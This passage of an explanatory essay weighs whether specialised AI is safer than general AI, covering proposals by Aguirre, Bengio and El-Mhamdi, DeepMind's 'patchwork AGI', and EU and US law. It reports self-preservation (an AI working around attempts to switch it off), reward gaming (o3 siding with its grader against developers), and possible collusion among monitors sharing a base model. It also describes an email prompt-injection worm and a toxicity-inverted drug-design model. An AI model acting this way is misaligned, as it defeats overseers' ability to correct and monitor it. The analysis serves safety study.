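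| It works around obstacles, including attempts to switch it off, to finish a job | Only training on tasks where this pays, especially long ones |
| It does what its grader rewards against its developers' wishes | Reinforcement learning, and enough knowledge to think about graders |
| Training on one subject changes its behaviour on others | Broad earlier training, whether or not it is an agent |
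| It learns a different rule from the one its developers meant | Nothing special: any trained system can |
| It pleases people in ways that harm them | Nothing special: any design can, if its makers select for popularity |

The bounded-task argument is strongest against the first two claims, which lead to the worst outcomes, but does little against the others. Højmark and colleagues mention two well-known cases in which a narrow system learned the wrong rule. A game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. A network trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. The game-playing agent had acquired a goal that nobody intended. The X-ray network had no goals, but its mistake could still have hurt patients.

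Drexler worries most about the last row. Companies select AI systems for pleasing people, and he thinks this could damage people's judgement and values on a large scale even if no system has goals of its own. His example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. It has one narrow job and no use for power or survival, yet he blames it for addiction and political polarisation.

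## Could specialised AI be chosen for the sake of safety?

The design of AI is partly a choice. Companies could build safer systems than their customers demand, and governments could require them to. Researchers who want this have proposed quite different restrictions, and most of the proposals face the same few difficulties.

### Keeping three properties apart

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks nobody could control a system that combined all three at or above the level of the best humans, and he says people shouldn't build one until they know how to do it safely. Until then, he wants powerful tools that lack at least one of the three.

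Governments would first make companies report how much computing power they use to train and run AI, and then cap both. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm their systems cause even if nobody was careless. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt. The most capable systems would also need extensive safety guarantees before anyone built them. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, and those companies could build limits into the chips.

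A cap on computing is easier to enforce than a ban on a combination of properties, but the amount of computing doesn't show whether a system has that combination. Unless the law made an exception, a cap would restrict a huge weather model as much as a huge general agent. A fixed cap also becomes weaker over time, so governments would have to keep lowering it. If better algorithms make computing three times as effective each year, roughly the rate that Cotra's forecast missed, then after four years developers can match today's models with 1/81 of the computing.

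The liability rule depends on the combination of three properties, but autonomy is the easiest of them to add afterwards. A company could sell a general model that only answers questions, claim the exemption, and leave its customers to connect the model to a browser and a bank account. The law would have to specify who pays when such an agent does damage.

### A scientist that doesn't act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" with broad abilities but almost no autonomy. Its world model would produce theories that could explain the available data, and another part would answer questions by working out what those theories imply. Its developers wouldn't train it to imitate or please people, because Bengio and his colleagues think such training can produce deception and a drive for self-preservation.

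The system would consider many theories at once and weight each by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody wants to change a process in a chemical plant. One theory, with a 90% chance of being right, implies a 1% risk of a leak. Another, with a 10% chance, implies a 60% risk. The overall risk is

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 60% = 6.9%

A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report 1%. Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates as a guardrail for AI agents that other people build despite the risks. The Scientist AI would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. If that limit were 5%, the software would block the change to the plant.

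The experiments on OpenAI's o3 give some reason to favour this design. Reinforcement learning taught that model to side with its grader, and a model trained only to give accurate probabilities gets less reward for pleasing anyone. But a system that can predict which actions will cause harm can also predict which will make money. Its owner could write a short program that repeatedly asks it for the most profitable action and carries that action out, which would make the scientist part of an agent. The design is therefore safe only if the people who control it don't use it this way. It was still a research plan when the paper appeared, so nobody could test whether it would be as useful as an agent.

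### Systems that people can specify and check

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, would restrict the number of tasks outsiders can ask a system to perform. They call a system general if that number is large, regardless of what happens inside it. A recommendation system with trillions of weights is therefore specialised if it only makes recommendations.

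Drexler and others have argued that separate modules with clearly defined jobs are easier to test. One such module is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It does nothing else, so researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all modern software uses it.

A defined job also makes clear what a module doesn't need. A translation model needs text and computing power, but not the internet, a webcam or anybody's files. If engineers withhold these, a hacker who takes over the model can do only limited damage.

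El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that general models are harder to protect from people who plant harmful examples in the training data, because hardly anything looks out of place in a copy of the web, whereas a recipe would stand out in a collection of X-rays. They accept that learning from varied data can improve accuracy. Stein's paradox in statistics shows that someone estimating three or more unrelated quantities can reduce the total expected error by using all the data for every estimate. But they argue that this result leaves out the computing required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from.

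The argument is weaker when it comes to checking that a system does what it should. Programmers can sometimes prove, before releasing an ordinary program, that it meets its specification. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that neural networks are poorly suited to such proofs, and that people can't fully specify jobs like translation or drafting emails. A complete specification might run to more than a million lines of code. For other jobs, such as moderating hate speech, people disagree about the right answer.

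For these jobs, El-Mhamdi and colleagues would specify who decides what the system should do. A constitution can similarly set out how a country makes its criminal law, even though nobody can write down the correct punishment for every crime. In one project, a food charity and its donors, recipients and volunteers all had votes on how a program should distribute donations. This seems a fair way to choose what a system should do, but a vote can't establish whether a neural network does it.

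Specialised AI would still be easier to test and do less damage when something goes wrong, and those benefits are worth having. A narrowly trained model may also fail in an obvious way outside its field. When Leitão Filho and colleagues asked their beam-calculation model about history and literature, it repeated itself and produced nothing coherent. A specialised version of a general model would usually answer those questions fluently.

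### What competitors would gain

A company or country that ignored these restrictions could get ahead of those that observed them. Aguirre answers that most of the expected benefit of AGI is an illusion, because AGI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". People could get the cures and inventions they want from tools instead. This would remove the reason to race only if everyone believed it. A single competitor that expects to keep control of its AGI is enough to start a race, and powerful people do expect to benefit. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

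This is why Aguirre also wants liability and caps. Liability alone might not be enough. In another invented example, a general agent would earn a company an extra $2 billion a year, but with a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it wouldn't build the agent. But a company worth only $100 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is $1 billion a year and building the agent is still profitable. Liability works better against accidents that a company can afford to pay for.

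Caps don't have this problem, but they need to apply almost everywhere. Aguirre would start with national laws, then move to international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. Controlling chips can slow the training of new models, but does little about capable models that anyone can already download.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues don't think specialisation puts anyone at a disadvantage. They cite Adam Smith's pin factory, where dividing the work into 18 operations greatly increased output, and David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. According to Ricardo, even a producer that is worse at everything is worth trading with if it concentrates on what it does relatively well. By the same logic, a weak specialised model can be worth using while a strong general one is busy with harder work. This explains why specialised systems survive, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to stop building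 general ones.

They also acknowledge that software companies gain by combining products, as Microsoft does with its office programs. Making a system general may benefit its owner, they write, even when other people would be better off not depending on it. Customers who want convenience are unlikely to correct this by themselves.

### Danger within one field

A narrow system can still be very dangerous. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment with their drug-design program. The program normally penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic, but the researchers changed it to reward predicted toxicity. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers didn't make any of them. The program did only one task and had no goals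 of its own, and removing its internet access would have made no difference because the danger was in its output.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that a module with very limited access can do harm if people or other programs act on its output without checking it. For example, an attacker can email hidden instructions to a language model that answers messages automatically. The model then repeats the instructions in its replies, and the attack spreads from inbox to inbox. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that specialisation at least makes such risks easier to think through.

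Aguirre answers that tools pose risks "we can govern, like those of other powerful technologies". A government can restrict access to a program that designs toxins without restricting translation software, which is harder when one model offers both. Whether this is reassuring depends on the field in which the tool is used. An engineered epidemic could kill more people than almost any accident with an existing technology, even if the program that designed the virus had no goals of its own.

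### One fault in many products

A flaw in a base model can reach every product built on it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a comparable case from ordinary software. In 2023, foreign hackers broke into Microsoft's online email service to target particular American institutions, but the intrusion may have endangered all of Microsoft's customers because its cloud services are so closely connected.

AI systems that share a base model are also less useful as checks on each other. Suppose one system writes programs, another reviews them, and each misses 10% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the flaws get past both. If half of each system's misses come from a blind spot in the base model they share, about 5.3% get past both, and a company may overestimate how much protection the second system adds.

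El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend building several different, interchangeable versions of each module. The social network Bluesky uses this kind of design, in which different organisations can store posts, label them and choose what to show. For AI, it would mean paying for several base models, which would probably still share some faults because developers train them on much of the same text.

A shared model does have the advantage that its developer can correct a fault once, but the correction doesn't automatically reach adapted copies. A company that downloaded the model a year ago and fine-tuned it would have to notice the new version and repeat the fine-tuning.

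### General ability from narrow parts

Restrictions on individual systems may also fail to limit what those systems can do together. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use the term "patchwork AGI" for a group of narrower agents that together have general ability. They give the example of a financial report that no single agent could write. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. A coordinating agent assigns the work and combines the results. With enough agents, such a group might be able to do most of what people can.

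This resembles Drexler's collection of services, except that nobody would have to plan it. Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, as agents gain skills, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better coordinator. It could also happen without a coordinator, because agents could find one another and buy the skills they lack. People might not notice, since there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

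Aguirre welcomes combinations of tools as long as people keep overseeing them, but involving people isn't enough to ensure oversight. Tomašev and colleagues describe groups in which agents set the objectives and hire human experts for narrow tasks, such as manual work. A company running such a group could truthfully say that people took part at every stage, even if none of them could have changed the plan.

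Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market rules would separate agents from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information through approved channels, and a person would check their output before it had any real-world effect. These restrictions would make a patchwork much safer, but would also rule out much of what customers want from agents such as OpenAI's Dots.

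The four layers work well together only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Agents built on the same base model could weaken several layers at once, especially if other copies of that model do the monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues mention that copies would have fewer conflicting aims, which helps them coordinate. Having fewer conflicting aims would presumably also help them collude.

### How laws draw the line

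A law that treats specialised AI more leniently has to define it, and a general model adapted for coding is a good test of the definition. Suppose a company takes a general model that another developer trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. It trains the model further on programming, using 10^24 operations, and sells it only as a programming assistant. (The figures are invented, but Cursor's Composer 2 is a real product of this kind.)

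Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is general-purpose if it shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. How a company markets the model doesn't matter. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however much computing its training took. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which its developer has to assess and reduce.

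The coding model is still general-purpose under the Act if it can also write essays and answer medical questions, as most such models can. But the company that adapted it probably wouldn't take on a model developer's duties, because under the guidelines those normally apply only if the adaptation uses more than a third as much computing as the original training, and this one used about 3%. The original developer remains responsible for the model it released.

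The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that some specialised systems therefore face more restrictions than general ones, and they blame lobbying for this. They compare it to giving a family doctor more freedom to operate on eyes than an eye surgeon. The comparison is a little unfair, because the rules also cover a general model when someone uses it to screen applicants. But the customer may then have to take on the duties, and probably knows much less about the model than its developer.

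Wang and colleagues classify systems by how developers built them, so they would presumably also call the coding model general-purpose. By that standard, a network trained from scratch to find bugs in labelled examples of code would be task-specific, even if both products did the same job equally well.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would restrict AI systems mainly on the basis of dangerous abilities. It would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most cognitive tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail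 violators*. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, and any one of them is enough for a ban. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call also mentions systems that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify their own functions.

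A good coding model could well be illegal under this list. Much of AI research is programming, and a model that understands software well enough to repair security flaws can often exploit them too. Reason, which opposes the bill, points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs.

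The table compares the results for the coding model, including how it would fit the researchers' proposals.

| Test | What matters | The coding model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | What the model can do | General-purpose |
| Wang and colleagues | How developers built it | General-purpose |
| El-Mhamdi and colleagues | How many tasks outsiders can request | Specialised if it accepts only programming work |
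| Aguirre | Whether autonomy, generality and intelligence are all high | Depends largely on how independently it works |
| Scientist AI | Whether it acts | Doesn't fit if it runs its own code |
| US bill | Dangerous abilities and training computing | Probably banned, and its base model is above the limit for the pause |

An early summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to match people across a broad range of tasks. That wording would have mattered for specialised versions of very capable general models, because a company can often make them general again by changing a page of instructions. Removing the instructions that limit the coding model to programming would make it general by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' test, but wouldn't change its classification under the EU Act, since the model could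 do the other tasks all along. The list of precursor traits would apply either way, because a model that can automate AI research has a banned trait even if it can only program.
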